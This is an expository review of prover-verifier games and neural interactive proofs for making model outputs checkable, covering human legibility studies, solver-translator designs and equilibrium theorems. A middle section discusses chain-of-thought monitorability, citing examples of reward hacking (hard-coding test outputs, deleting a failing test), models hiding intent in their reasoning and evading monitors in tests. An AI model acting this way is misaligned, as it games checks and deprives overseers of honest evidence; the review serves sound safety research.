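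Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the lost accuracy may be too pessimistic. In their setup, the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text, so pressure to write simply also limited how it could think. They suggest that one model could solve the problem and a second could write the explanation, perhaps with little or no loss of accuracy.

### The main human study

The evidence that people could follow the helpful prover comes from a larger and more careful study than the pilot. Kirchner and colleagues took solutions to GSM8K test problems from the original prover, the baseline at two stages, and the helpful prover at the end of each round. For each prover and problem, they kept at most one correct and one wrong solution. In each round, they left out about a third of the problems because 128 attempts at each produced only correct or only wrong solutions.

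The researchers assigned the solutions at random to 75 contractors, so that each person saw equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from each stage. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator, scratch paper or the internet. If time ran out, they had to guess. Their pay did not depend on accuracy, they were not told whether they were right, and none worked for more than four hours. The researchers excluded four people whose verdicts were no better than chance. They collected 15,983 judgments, more than 200 per person.

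Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the last round, they were as accurate as they were with the original prover's solutions. Since accuracy rose to reach that level, the early rounds must have made the solutions harder to judge, and the later rounds reversed this.

The random assignment makes this much better evidence than the pilot, because practice and fatigue should have affected all rounds about equally. The missing problems may have biased the results, though. A more accurate prover makes its remaining mistakes on harder problems, so the contractors may have judged harder problems in later rounds. If so, legibility would have improved more than measured. The baseline could also have looked less legible than it was, because it was the most accurate prover.

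A more serious problem is that the contractors were told to judge "the validity of the whole solution", but a solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct. A contractor who followed the instructions and rejected a solution because of a bad step would have been recorded as wrong if the final answer was right.

The researchers' example task shows how this can happen. The task is to find the total weight of several coloured animals and their container. The solution includes the statement "the pink frog is a green toad", although in the problem the two only weigh the same, and then reaches the correct total of 260 pounds. The contractors had instructions to be lenient about language, so most would probably accept this solution, but a strict reader might not.

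This matters most for the baseline, whose solutions late in training often had a right answer but unintelligible reasoning. Some of the drop in human accuracy may come from people sensibly rejecting such solutions. The published results give only overall accuracy, without separate figures for right answers that people rejected and wrong answers that they accepted. Those figures would settle the point, and the second matters more for safety.

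The study also doesn't show which part of the game preserved legibility. It covered one reward, the signed relative one, and one size of verifier. The only human test without a sneaky role was in the flawed pilot. The prover was also legible from the start, probably because it had been fine-tuned on human-written derivations, and the researchers reported no human judgments for the models without that fine-tuning. So the study supports the claim that the game can keep a legible model legible, but provides less evidence about whether it can make an illegible one legible.

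### Did the readers check the reasoning?

Kirchner and colleagues conclude that training against small verifiers is a plausible way to make a large model's output more legible to people. This would help with models more capable than their readers only if the readers are checking the argument. They could instead be solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, which is easy with grade-school arithmetic but stops working when the problem is too hard for them.

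Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested the difference directly. They showed 19 undergraduates answers to competition maths problems, with or without the model's written justification. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight without. Three language models judged answers to the same 40 problems, both with and without reasoning first.

| Judge | Accuracy with the answer only | Accuracy with answer and justification |
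|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Models, reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The students did about as well without the justification, and with only about 150 judgments of each kind, the small drop could easily be chance. The models that answered immediately were close to guessing until they saw the justification. So a written argument helps most when readers can't work out the answer themselves, which is the situation prover-verifier games are meant for.

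OpenAI's study never showed its contractors an answer without a solution, so nobody knows how well they would have done with the answer alone. They can't have completely ignored what they read, because their accuracy depended on which prover had written the solution. The instructions also told them they didn't need to solve the problem. But some of the effect may have been indirect, because a long, confusing solution uses up time that a person could otherwise spend solving the problem.

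The same question applies to the small verifiers. Kirchner and colleagues assume that the verifier could not produce a solution without the prover's help, however much data it received. Attacks fooled the smaller verifiers, so these could not solve every problem, since a verifier that knew the answer would not accept a wrong one. But no attack after round 0 fooled the verifier at 1/100 of the prover's compute, which could mean that it had learned either to check reasoning or to do grade-school maths.

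A simple experiment to help tell these apart would be to corrupt one step of a correct solution and leave the final answer unchanged. The score should fall if the verifier relies on the steps and stay the same if it only compares the answer with its own. The training does little to teach the verifier to lower the score, because a program would label the corrupted solution as correct.

### Right answers, bad steps and missing labels

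Labelling only the final answer may do little harm in grade-school arithmetic, because a false step usually leads to a false answer. In harder mathematics the connection is weaker, and a proof may have no final answer to check. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) examined models' attempts at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, but flawed logic was the most common error, and o3-mini, one of the best reasoning models tested, often dismissed essential steps as "trivial". Models have improved greatly since then, but the study still shows that a proof can be presented convincingly and be invalid. A verifier trained on final answers would have no labels from which to learn to tell such a proof from a valid one.

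Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on known answers, and they expect it to be less relevant where correct answers are too difficult or expensive to collect. They mainly hope that a model that learns to write checkable solutions in many fields with known answers might do the same in fields without them. They trained on a single dataset, so they have no evidence on this. They also suggest that a verifier could use signals that need no labels, such as whether several solutions to the same problem agree. Another limitation is that some judgments can't be explained in words. People easily recognise a face, for example, but can rarely explain how they know whose it is.

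As an advantage, OpenAI points out that the training needs no human demonstrations or ratings of clear writing. The contractors only tested the result. This makes the main study more impressive, since nothing in the training rewarded the prover for pleasing people. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model seemed to carry over to humans. One plausible reason is that small models and hurried people both have trouble with skipped steps and several calculations packed into one line.

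The 45-second limit narrows this conclusion. Kirchner and colleagues call it only one of many ways to measure legibility. It favours solutions that a person can judge quickly over long ones, even when the length comes from useful detail. A mathematician who spends a month on a proof might want more detail than a contractor has time to read, but the study did not test such readers.

### Later evidence

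Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no replication of the game with harder problems or new human judges. The only replication they found, by Kim and Lee, also used grade-school maths and had no human test. Others may have been published elsewhere, but for now the claim that the game keeps solutions legible to people rests on OpenAI's study alone.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gives more recent evidence about the problem the game was meant to solve. It studies reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Developers now train these models in a way that resembles OpenAI's baseline, and the paper describes this training as aimed largely at getting the final answer right.

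People do find some of the resulting text hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), 100 participants rated four kinds of reasoning text, 25 for each kind. DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning averaged about 3.4 out of 5 for interpretability, while summaries of it scored around 4.5. Yet training on the raw reasoning gave three of four small models their highest accuracy. Participants only rated how clear the text seemed and did not have to find errors in it.

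Zhu and colleagues did measure error detection, mostly with language models as judges. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models' justifications tended to be among the least helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones. This difference in helpfulness came mainly from wrong answers. In one 8-billion-parameter model, a stage of training on preferred responses also made errors harder to catch. The judges caught 72 percent of the wrong grade-school answers that had fooled them without a justification before that stage, and 60 percent after it.

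Rewriting the justifications as numbered steps or in simpler language made results on grade-school maths slightly worse for all three models that Zhu and colleagues tested. If this carries over to human readers, the helpful prover's tidier style can't be the whole reason people could judge its solutions. A more likely reason is that it spelled out steps that the original prover had skipped.

But the trade-off between accuracy and legibility varies between models. Roytburg and colleagues gave weak models partial reasoning from 12 open reasoning models and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. The most accurate reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh by this measure, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. The overall correlation between accuracy and usefulness to the weaker models was only −0.39.

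They also tested whether such reasoning is easier for weak models to check. It was easier on maths problems, where a weak model that flagged an error was more often right if the reasoning came from one of the more useful models. On graduate-level science questions, the connection disappeared once they controlled for length, probably because the weak models lacked the facts to check the claims.

Length also seems to affect models and people differently. In Roytburg and colleagues' data, longer reasoning tended to be more useful to the weaker models, with a correlation of 0.68, whereas OpenAI's contractors did worst with the baseline's long solutions. A small model can read several thousand words in seconds, so a prover trained with one as its verifier may write more than a person has time to check.

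## Separating the solving from the explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could explain the answer. Kim and Lee, of the South Korean university KAIST, tried this in 2026. In their setup, a solver works out the problem, and a translator rewrites the solver's working as a solution that a small verifier can check.

Training runs in this order:

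1. Train the solver on half of the problems, with a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 for any other. Then freeze it and sample 16 solutions to every problem in both halves.
2. Train a verifier, on the half the solver has not seen, to tell translations with right answers from translations with wrong ones.
3. Freeze the verifier. Train one model to translate in two roles, faithful and sneaky. Stop early if the sneaky translations score higher on average than the faithful ones on problems the solver got right.
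4. Add the new translations to the verifier's data and go back to step 2.

Kim and Lee ran eight rounds. They gave each round's translations twice the weight of the previous round's, so the newest made up about half of the verifier's examples, whereas OpenAI weighted every round equally. The verifier's scores affect only the translator, and the solver never receives a reward for writing clearly.

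### Complete, sound and faithful

OpenAI's definition of completeness required the helpful prover to get every problem right as well as convince the verifier. Kim and Lee object that a model can be wrong about some problems and still give good, checkable proofs for the others. They therefore take correctness out of the definition. Let *s* be the solver's solution to problem *x*, and τ(*s*) the translation:

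- Completeness: for every problem where the answer in τ(*s*) is correct, *v*(*x*, τ(*s*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem and every possible solution with a wrong answer, the verifier's score is 0.
- Faithfulness: for every problem, τ(*s*) gives the same final answer as *s*.

Completeness is now easier to satisfy. A system that is always wrong counts as complete, because it has no correct answers for the verifier to accept. The definition no longer measures how useful the system is, so the solver's accuracy has to be measured separately.

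"Faithful" here means only that the translator's final answer matches the solver's. The translator's instructions are to use "the exact same reasoning and answer" as the solver, but the reward depends only on whether the final answers match. A translator that discarded the solver's working and wrote a new argument for the same answer would still count as faithful.

The sneaky translator receives both the solver's working and the true answer, so it can avoid giving the correct answer by accident without solving the problem itself. It only has to make a wrong answer convincing, either by introducing an error or by copying the solver's reasoning if that already contains a persuasive mistake.

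### The theorem

The verifier's objective is the same as in OpenAI's game. The translator's objective has one change, which is that the faithful role requires agreement with the solver instead of a correct answer. Let *f* be 1 if the translation keeps the solver's answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c* be 1 if the sneaky translation τ′ has the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The translator maximises

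R_T = ½ E[ *r*(*v*(*x*, τ(*s*)), *f*) ] + ½ E[ *r*(*v*(*x*, τ′(*s*, *y*)), 1 − *c*) ],

where *y* is the true answer and the reward *r* meets the same two conditions as in OpenAI's theorem.

Kim and Lee proved that a verifier and a translator belong to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if the translator is faithful and the pair is complete and sound. The proof follows OpenAI's, with an extra case for problems that the solver gets wrong. In that case, the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, as the other translator does, and a sound verifier gives both a score of 0. The faithful translator still can't do better by correcting the mistake, because breaking its role would lower its reward.

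Like OpenAI's theorem, this one assumes the verifier could choose a perfect rule, so it gives no reason to expect a translation to be easier to check than the original.

### Rewarding a convincing translation of a wrong solution

In the theorem, the faithful translator gets a higher reward for a more convincing translation, even when the solver is wrong. This does no harm at the equilibrium, where the verifier rejects every wrong answer. Before training reaches the equilibrium, however, such a reward would teach the translator to make the solver's mistakes as convincing as possible, and users would then read its translations.

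Kim and Lee trained with a different reward, which adapts OpenAI's signed relative reward to four translations of the same solution. They divide each translation's relative score by the standard deviation of the scores to get a normalised score. A translation gets −2 if it scores at or below the average or changes the solver's answer. Any other translation gets its normalised score if the solver was right, and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

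Here is an example with four translations that all keep the solver's answer:

| Translation | Verifier's score | Normalised score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| B | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| C | −1 | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| D | −3 | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

If the solver was wrong, the most convincing translation, A, now gets a lower reward than B. But C and D, which the verifier correctly scores low, get lower rewards than either. With only four translations, a normalised score can't exceed 1.73, so a convincing translation of a wrong solution is always penalised less than an unconvincing one.

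The learning algorithm compares each reward with the average of the other three. A is 0.14 ahead and B is 1.33 ahead, while C and D are each 0.74 behind, so training makes A and B more likely. The same tendency holds for any four different scores. Multiplying each reward by its normalised score, *v*′, and adding the results gives the sum of 2*v*′ − *v*′² over the above-average translations, which is positive whenever *v*′ is less than 2.

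The reversed sign weakens the incentive to make wrong solutions convincing, but the flat penalty keeps that incentive from disappearing. If unconvincing translations of wrong solutions got 0 instead of −2, the incentive would reverse. Even then, the faithful translator could respond only to the extent that it could detect the solver's mistakes itself, because it isn't given the true answer.

### Accuracy without the tax

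Kim and Lee used the same Llama-2 and Qwen2 models and the same problems as in their rebuilt version of OpenAI's game, where the helpful prover had reached only 22.3 percent accuracy. On 1,024 test problems, the translator was right 56.9 percent of the time and the solver 57.0 percent, a difference of one problem. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 percent of cases.

The legibility tax disappeared, but the design made this almost certain. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, and the reward penalises any other ending. A program that deleted all the working and printed only the answer would also eliminate the tax. There is little evidence on whether the translations are easier to check, which is the important question.

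Kim and Lee ran no test with human readers and reported no figures for how well the verifier judged test solutions. They found that the sneaky translator needed more training steps in the second round than in the first to find convincing errors, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. They also observed that faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. A preliminary run with a smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, gave little visible improvement in legibility.

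One published example shows why shorter solutions aren't always easier to check. The problem asks for the total number of books a library lent if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The trained solver calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. The untrained translator repeated both steps in a wordy five-part solution. By round 8, the faithful translator gave yesterday's 42 books, calculated today's 126, and wrote "Answer: 168" without showing the addition.

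The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has essentially the same two steps as the faithful version but a different last line, "Answer: 126 books". To tell which is right, a reader must do the missing addition or notice that the question asks for a total. Kim and Lee describe the faithful version as getting "straight to the point". One example can't show how often the translator drops the decisive step, but the reward doesn't prevent this if the verifier can do the step itself.

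### How much of the gain comes from thinking first

The gap between 56.9 and 22.3 percent probably overstates the benefit of a separate translator. In the ordinary game, the prover writes its checkable solution straight away, while the decoupled system first gets up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve the problem and then up to 2,048 more to translate the solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of prior reasoning may have been another main cause of the ordinary prover's low accuracy.

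A fairer comparison would let a single prover reason in a scratch space hidden from the verifier before it writes its solution. If that prover also reached about 57 percent, the benefit would come from the scratch space, and a second model would be unnecessary for accuracy. This is the obvious comparison for current reasoning models, which already reason before writing an answer. The models in the experiment were small and, by 2026, several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about how a capable solver and translator would behave.

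### What to do with the wrong answers

The solver and translator together still get 43 percent of the test problems wrong, about 440 out of 1,024. A complete and sound verifier would reject all of these answers and accept the other 57 percent. Every answer the system gave would then be right, and users would know when it had no trustworthy answer. That would be much more useful than a solver with the same accuracy and no verifier.

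The benefit of an imperfect verifier depends mostly on how many wrong answers it accepts. If it accepts 95 percent of the right answers and 5 percent of the wrong ones, it accepts 56 percent of all answers, and about 4 percent of those are wrong. If it accepts 20 percent of the wrong ones instead, about 14 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. Because Kim and Lee don't report these rates, we can't tell from their accuracy figures alone how far a user could trust an accepted answer.

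A rejection also doesn't show whether the solver was wrong or the translation of a correct solution was unclear. A new translation can help only if the first was unclear, since a faithful translator isn't allowed to change the answer. If the solution is wrong, the system has to go back to the solver.

Each time the solver tries again, there is another chance that a wrong solution will pass the verifier. A system that retries until something passes should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a higher score after each failure.

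The translator's training may also have prepared it poorly for the solver's mistakes. Kim and Lee trained it on the same problems that the solver had already trained on for eight passes. The solver was probably right more often on those than on new problems, so the translator would have seen fewer wrong solutions in training than in the test.

### Training the reasoning or a separate explanation

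Kirchner and colleagues also had a safety reason for proposing a separate explanation. They warned that any training pressure on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, could make the model more likely to hide its intent.

Suppose a coding model writes in its chain of thought that it will pass a test by hard-coding the expected output. If the reward penalises such statements, the model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan. The second may be easier to learn, because the model keeps whatever reward the cheating earns.

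Kim and Lee's design avoids this pressure because the verifier never scores the solver's working. A monitor (a person or another model that looks for misbehaviour) can still read that working. Using two separate models also gives better protection than using one model that first thinks and then explains. A single model produces both texts with the same weights, so training the explanation could also change the reasoning.

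But the translation can't be used to monitor how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution lets a reader check whether the answer is correct, whatever process produced it, while an explanation describes that process. If a solver guesses an answer and the translator then finds a valid proof, the reader can accept the answer on the strength of the proof, which is usually enough in mathematics.

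A separate explanation is often not enough when the model acts in the world. It could correctly show that a program passes all its tests but leave out that the model first deleted the test it couldn't pass. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that reading the chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and final outputs. A separate explanation is also an output, so replacing the chain of thought with it would remove the better source of evidence.

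It makes sense to keep both the explanation, for the person who needs to check the answer, and the chain of thought, for the monitor. The monitor could also compare the two and look for reasons in the chain of thought that the explanation leaves out. Kim and Lee's reward compares only their final answers.

### OpenAI's practice in 2026

This arrangement works only if the chain of thought remains informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, among others, warned that it might become less so and recommended that developers consider how their training decisions affect it. The most direct precaution is to hide the chain of thought from graders, the language models that score a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning.

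OpenAI found that this precaution had failed in some of the training for its recent models, where graders had scored transcripts that included the chain of thought. It called this accidental and published an analysis that gave evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with the analysis. This is reassuring about limited, accidental exposure, but a prover-verifier game that trained the chain of thought directly would apply such pressure deliberately and for several rounds.

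Keeping graders away may still not be enough. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' poor control over their reasoning as a safeguard, because a model that can't shape its chain of thought can't easily use it to mislead a monitor. By September 2026 this safeguard had weakened. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

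Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports figures from the model's system card showing that Astra followed instructions to modify its reasoning in 60.9 percent of cases, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The figure was 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained no chain of thought, only calls to software tools, so a translator or monitor would have had no reasoning to read.

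OpenAI says the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. In its broader tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, which suggests that the risk may be confined mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI still calls preserving the ability to monitor the chain of thought a core research goal, but says it also needs ways to audit models that don't depend on it.

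Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. The document treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection, so that a failure in one layer need not be decisive.

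OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published the same month, helps explain why leaving the chain of thought alone may not preserve it. The study examined two indirect measures: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Better text prediction and some changes in model design improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could improve the second. OpenAI calls the measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more capable.

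A separate translator doesn't guarantee that the solver's original working stays readable. Kim and Lee's solver is under no pressure from the verifier, but it is still trained with reinforcement learning to give correct answers. OpenAI's baseline, which was trained only for correctness, ended up producing largely unintelligible solutions, so a monitor could also struggle to understand a solver's original working.

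Some researchers therefore propose training the chain of thought after all, but with a different target. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward uses no labels or monitor, so the model isn't trained against the monitor that will later check it.

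Researchers tested this training on three models whose reasoning had been made harder to monitor, by compressing it, training the model against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models that had not been altered in these ways, the training also made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict.

In principle, a private code could also satisfy this reward, just as a comma and a full stop could stand for two classes in the cooperative games. The improvement with actual monitors suggests that the tested models did not simply learn such a code. But a chain of thought can predict a wrong answer as reliably as a right one. This training could therefore help a monitor predict what a model will do, but a user who needs to know whether the answer is correct would still need a verifier.

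## Letting the verifier ask questions over several rounds

In the games described so far, the verifier reads what the prover sends but can't ask questions about it. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier ask questions over several rounds, and they call this a "neural interactive proof" when both players are neural networks. A problem about graphs shows how much the verifier can gain by asking questions.

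A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show this in one message by writing down the relabelling, and the verifier can then check each line. But nobody knows of a short written proof that works for every pair of graphs that aren't isomorphic. Trying every relabelling soon becomes impractical, since a graph with twenty points has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them.

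Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, describe the standard way to check the claim that two graphs differ:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the labels of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs it came from.
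4. The verifier compares the answer with its coin toss.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover can always work out which one the verifier shuffled. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either graph, so the prover can only guess. A cheating prover passes one round with probability 1/2 and ten rounds with probability 1/1,024.

The verifier only has to shuffle labels and remember a coin toss, without comparing the two graphs itself. The test works because the verifier knows the answer to its own question, while a prover with a false claim has no way to find it out.

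### A general game for provers and verifiers

Hammond and Adam-Day describe many protocols as versions of a single game. Each version specifies who the players are, which of them share a channel for messages, and who may send a message at each step. Play ends when a verifier gives its verdict. They also set four conditions:

- The verifier that gives the verdict does best by being right as often as possible.
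- The verifiers can't solve the problem without useful messages from a prover.
- Any prover could solve the problem if it gave the verdict itself.
- The provers' goals conflict with the verifiers' goals in at least some cases.

They then compare seven protocols, four of them new. In the table, "any" means the conversation can have as many messages as the protocol allows, and the verdict counts as a message.

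| Protocol | Provers | Verifiers | Messages | Problems it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2021 game | 1 | 1 | 2 | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifiers | 2 | 1 | 2 | MA |
| Debate | 2 | 1 | Any | PSPACE |
| Questioning one prover (new) | 1 | 1 | Any | PSPACE |
| Questioning two provers (new) | 2 | 1 | Any | NEXP |
| Questioning one prover, zero-knowledge (new) | 1 | 3 | Any | PSPACE |
| Questioning two provers, zero-knowledge (new) | 2 | 3 | Any | NEXP |

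In debate, two provers argue for different answers in front of the verifier. MA is like NP, except that the verifier can toss coins and make occasional mistakes. PSPACE, the class in Shamir's theorem, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP is larger and includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

These classes are upper limits for an ideal verifier that runs in polynomial time and faces provers with unlimited computing power. A network trained on a few thousand conversations may fall far short of them, so the last column is a poor guide to which protocol will train best.

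### Where the 2021 theorem stops working

The 2021 theorem about verifier-leading equilibria assumes that a flawless checking rule is available. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this is a severe restriction, because a proof system that never accepts a false claim can handle only problems in NP. This rules out the coin-tossing test for graphs, since a cheating prover occasionally passes it by chance.

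So they allowed the verifier to choose its rule at random and sometimes make mistakes. A protocol now counts as valid if its completeness and soundness errors add up to less than 1. They argue that an equilibrium then may not be a valid protocol, and a valid protocol may not be an equilibrium.

A valid protocol may not be an equilibrium. In one example, the verifier always accepts the true claims and accepts each of two false claims with probability 3/8. The prover could raise one of those probabilities to 5/8 by changing one message, so it has a reason to switch, and the original pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. This failure is fairly harmless, because no available strategy can get a false claim accepted with probability above 5/8, and the protocol is still valid after the prover switches.

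The more serious failure is that an equilibrium may not be valid. The part of the printed example that is meant to show this contains a mistake: the prover's supposed equilibrium strategy does worse than another one it could use. But the explanation that Hammond and Adam-Day give, that a very common question can outweigh all the others, is right, and a simpler example supports it. Suppose the verifier has three rules, each of which is wrong on one of three questions whatever the prover sends:

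| Claim | How often it comes up | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First true claim | 98% | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Second true claim | 1% | Right | Wrong | Right |
| False claim | 1% | Right | Right | Wrong |

If the verifier picks each rule a third of the time, it accepts each true claim with probability 2/3 and the false one with probability 1/3. The errors add up to 2/3, so the protocol is valid. Repeating it and taking the majority verdict would make the errors arbitrarily small.

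The 2021 loss, however, is an average over questions. A verifier that minimises it never uses rule A, because that rule is wrong on the common claim, and picks B or C with equal probability. Its average loss is 0.014, compared with 0.41 for the even mixture, and it is right 99 percent of the time. But it accepts the second true claim and the false claim with the same probability, one half. Its error probabilities on those two claims add up to 1, so repeating the check cannot distinguish them.

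### Losses based on the worst case

For their own single-prover protocol, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the average with the worst case. Let ε_c be the highest probability that the verifier wrongly rejects any true claim, and ε_s the highest probability that it wrongly accepts any false claim, given the current prover. The losses are

- Prover's loss: L_p = ε_c − ε_s
- Verifier's loss: L_v = ε_c + ε_s

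Both players want true claims accepted, so ε_c has the same sign in both formulas. The prover wants false claims accepted and the verifier wants them rejected, so ε_s has opposite signs. The formulas no longer depend on how often a question comes up.

In the example with three rules, the verifier now does best by picking A or B with equal probability. It accepts each true claim half the time and never accepts the false one, so its loss is 0.5. Anyone who gets an acceptance can trust it, and a true claim has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected in ten runs in a row. However, the verifier is right only about 50 percent of the time in a single run, compared with 99 percent before.

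That tradeoff can be worthwhile when someone may be searching for the one false claim that gets past the verifier, such as a faulty program it would always accept.

By the main theorem, if a problem has a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form such a system if and only if they are at an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of this game. Unlike the 2021 theorem, this one allows the verifier to use randomness and make mistakes.

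These approximate equilibria can be far from exact, though. The prover's tolerance is 1 minus the lowest total error that any valid system achieves. If the best system has a total error of 0.1, a prover's loss can be almost 0.9 higher than with its best reply and still count as being at equilibrium, although that loss only ranges from −1 to 1. The verifier's tolerance allows any total error below 1. The theorem therefore nearly restates the definition of a valid system in terms of losses. This is still useful, because training works by reducing losses, but it doesn't guarantee that the verifier at an equilibrium will be good.

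### Two obstacles to training

In their ICLR 2025 presentation, Hammond and Adam-Day described these equilibria as challenging to reach. Training would have to minimise a worst-case loss and find a Stackelberg equilibrium, and ordinary methods do neither.

Training a verifier for the worst case is hard because the worst question may not be in the training data. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that training to minimize the average error is enough under two conditions. First, the worst error in a large sample must be close to the worst error overall. Second, a verifier trained on the average error must do nearly as well on the worst question in the sample as one trained to minimize the worst error.

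The first condition holds, for example, when similar questions always have similar error rates, since a large sample then contains something close to every possible question. This isn't true of programs, because changing one character can make a correct program faulty, and a verifier that is right about the original can easily be wrong about the changed version.

Another approach adds a third player, an adversary that picks the claims to be checked. It looks for the true claim and the false claim that the verifier is most likely to misjudge, and the other two players train on those. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that this game has the same equilibria as the original one if the verifier commits first and the prover second. But the adversary must be able to produce any claim, and someone has to label each one correctly. With mathematics or code, finding the hardest claims could be as difficult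 as the problem the verifier was meant to solve.

The other obstacle is finding the Stackelberg equilibrium, since the exact update to the verifier requires inverting a matrix, which is infeasible for large networks. A method called LOLA needs less computation because it replaces the inverted matrix with a single number, the prover's learning rate. LOLA may not converge. Combining it with another method can fix this, but convergence is guaranteed only if training starts near a stable point.

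### Questioning two provers separately

A verifier can check more if it questions two provers that can't communicate during the conversation. Hammond and Adam-Day compare this to cross-examination. For example, the verifier could ask one prover what a function in a program returns, then send part of that answer to the other and ask whether it fits the rest of the code. If the provers are lying, each has to invent details without knowing what the other has been asked.

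The provers may agree on a strategy and share a list of random numbers beforehand, so two copies of the same model meet the requirement as long as neither sees the other's conversation. Because the provers can plan together, the corresponding theorem treats them as a single player choosing a joint strategy. At an approximate equilibrium of this game, the verifier has to withstand every joint strategy.

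### Proving a claim without revealing anything else

A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns only that the claim is true. The coin-tossing test for graphs has this property when the verifier follows the rules, because the prover's answers only repeat the verifier's own coin tosses. But a dishonest verifier could send a third graph and find out which of the original two it matches. A general definition therefore has to cover verifiers that break the rules.

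The zero-knowledge version of the game adds a dishonest verifier, which tries to extract information from the prover, and a simulator. The simulator knows the right answer and tries to produce the same kind of conversation without talking to the prover. If nobody can tell the simulated conversations from the real ones, the dishonest verifier has learned nothing it couldn't have produced by itself.

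The prover's loss includes the difference between real and simulated conversations, but only as a second priority. Otherwise the prover could avoid revealing anything by sending the same empty message every time, which wouldn't prove anything. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that such proofs could make it harder to copy a model by querying it. They could also let AI systems consult each other without passing on private information or dangerous abilities.

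### Small graphs

The first experiment used 10,000 pairs of random graphs, each with 7 to 11 points. The claim was that the two graphs are isomorphic, the reverse of the claim in the coin-tossing test. The networks' messages could name only points in the graphs.

Hammond and Adam-Day limited the verifier using the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a simple way of telling graphs apart. The test labels each point with the number of its neighbours, then repeatedly updates every label using the neighbours' labels. Graphs that differ slightly may need several rounds before their labels differ. The verifier's graph network had two layers, enough for two rounds, and the prover's had five. About 70 percent of the non-isomorphic pairs needed more than two rounds. Since half of all pairs were isomorphic, a two-round verifier working alone could get only about 65 percent right.

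When the verifier could question one prover, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. The 2021 game, debate and the version with two provers gave no improvement. The benefit was largest for verifiers that were too small to solve the task alone but large enough to use the answers. Similarly, OpenAI found that its smallest verifier was too weak to learn from its prover.

Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the difference mainly to the task. The task has a simple solution in which the verifier picks a random point in one graph and asks the prover for the matching point in the other. If the graphs are isomorphic, the prover can always find a true match. If they aren't, the prover will sometimes have to name a point with different surroundings, which the verifier can notice.

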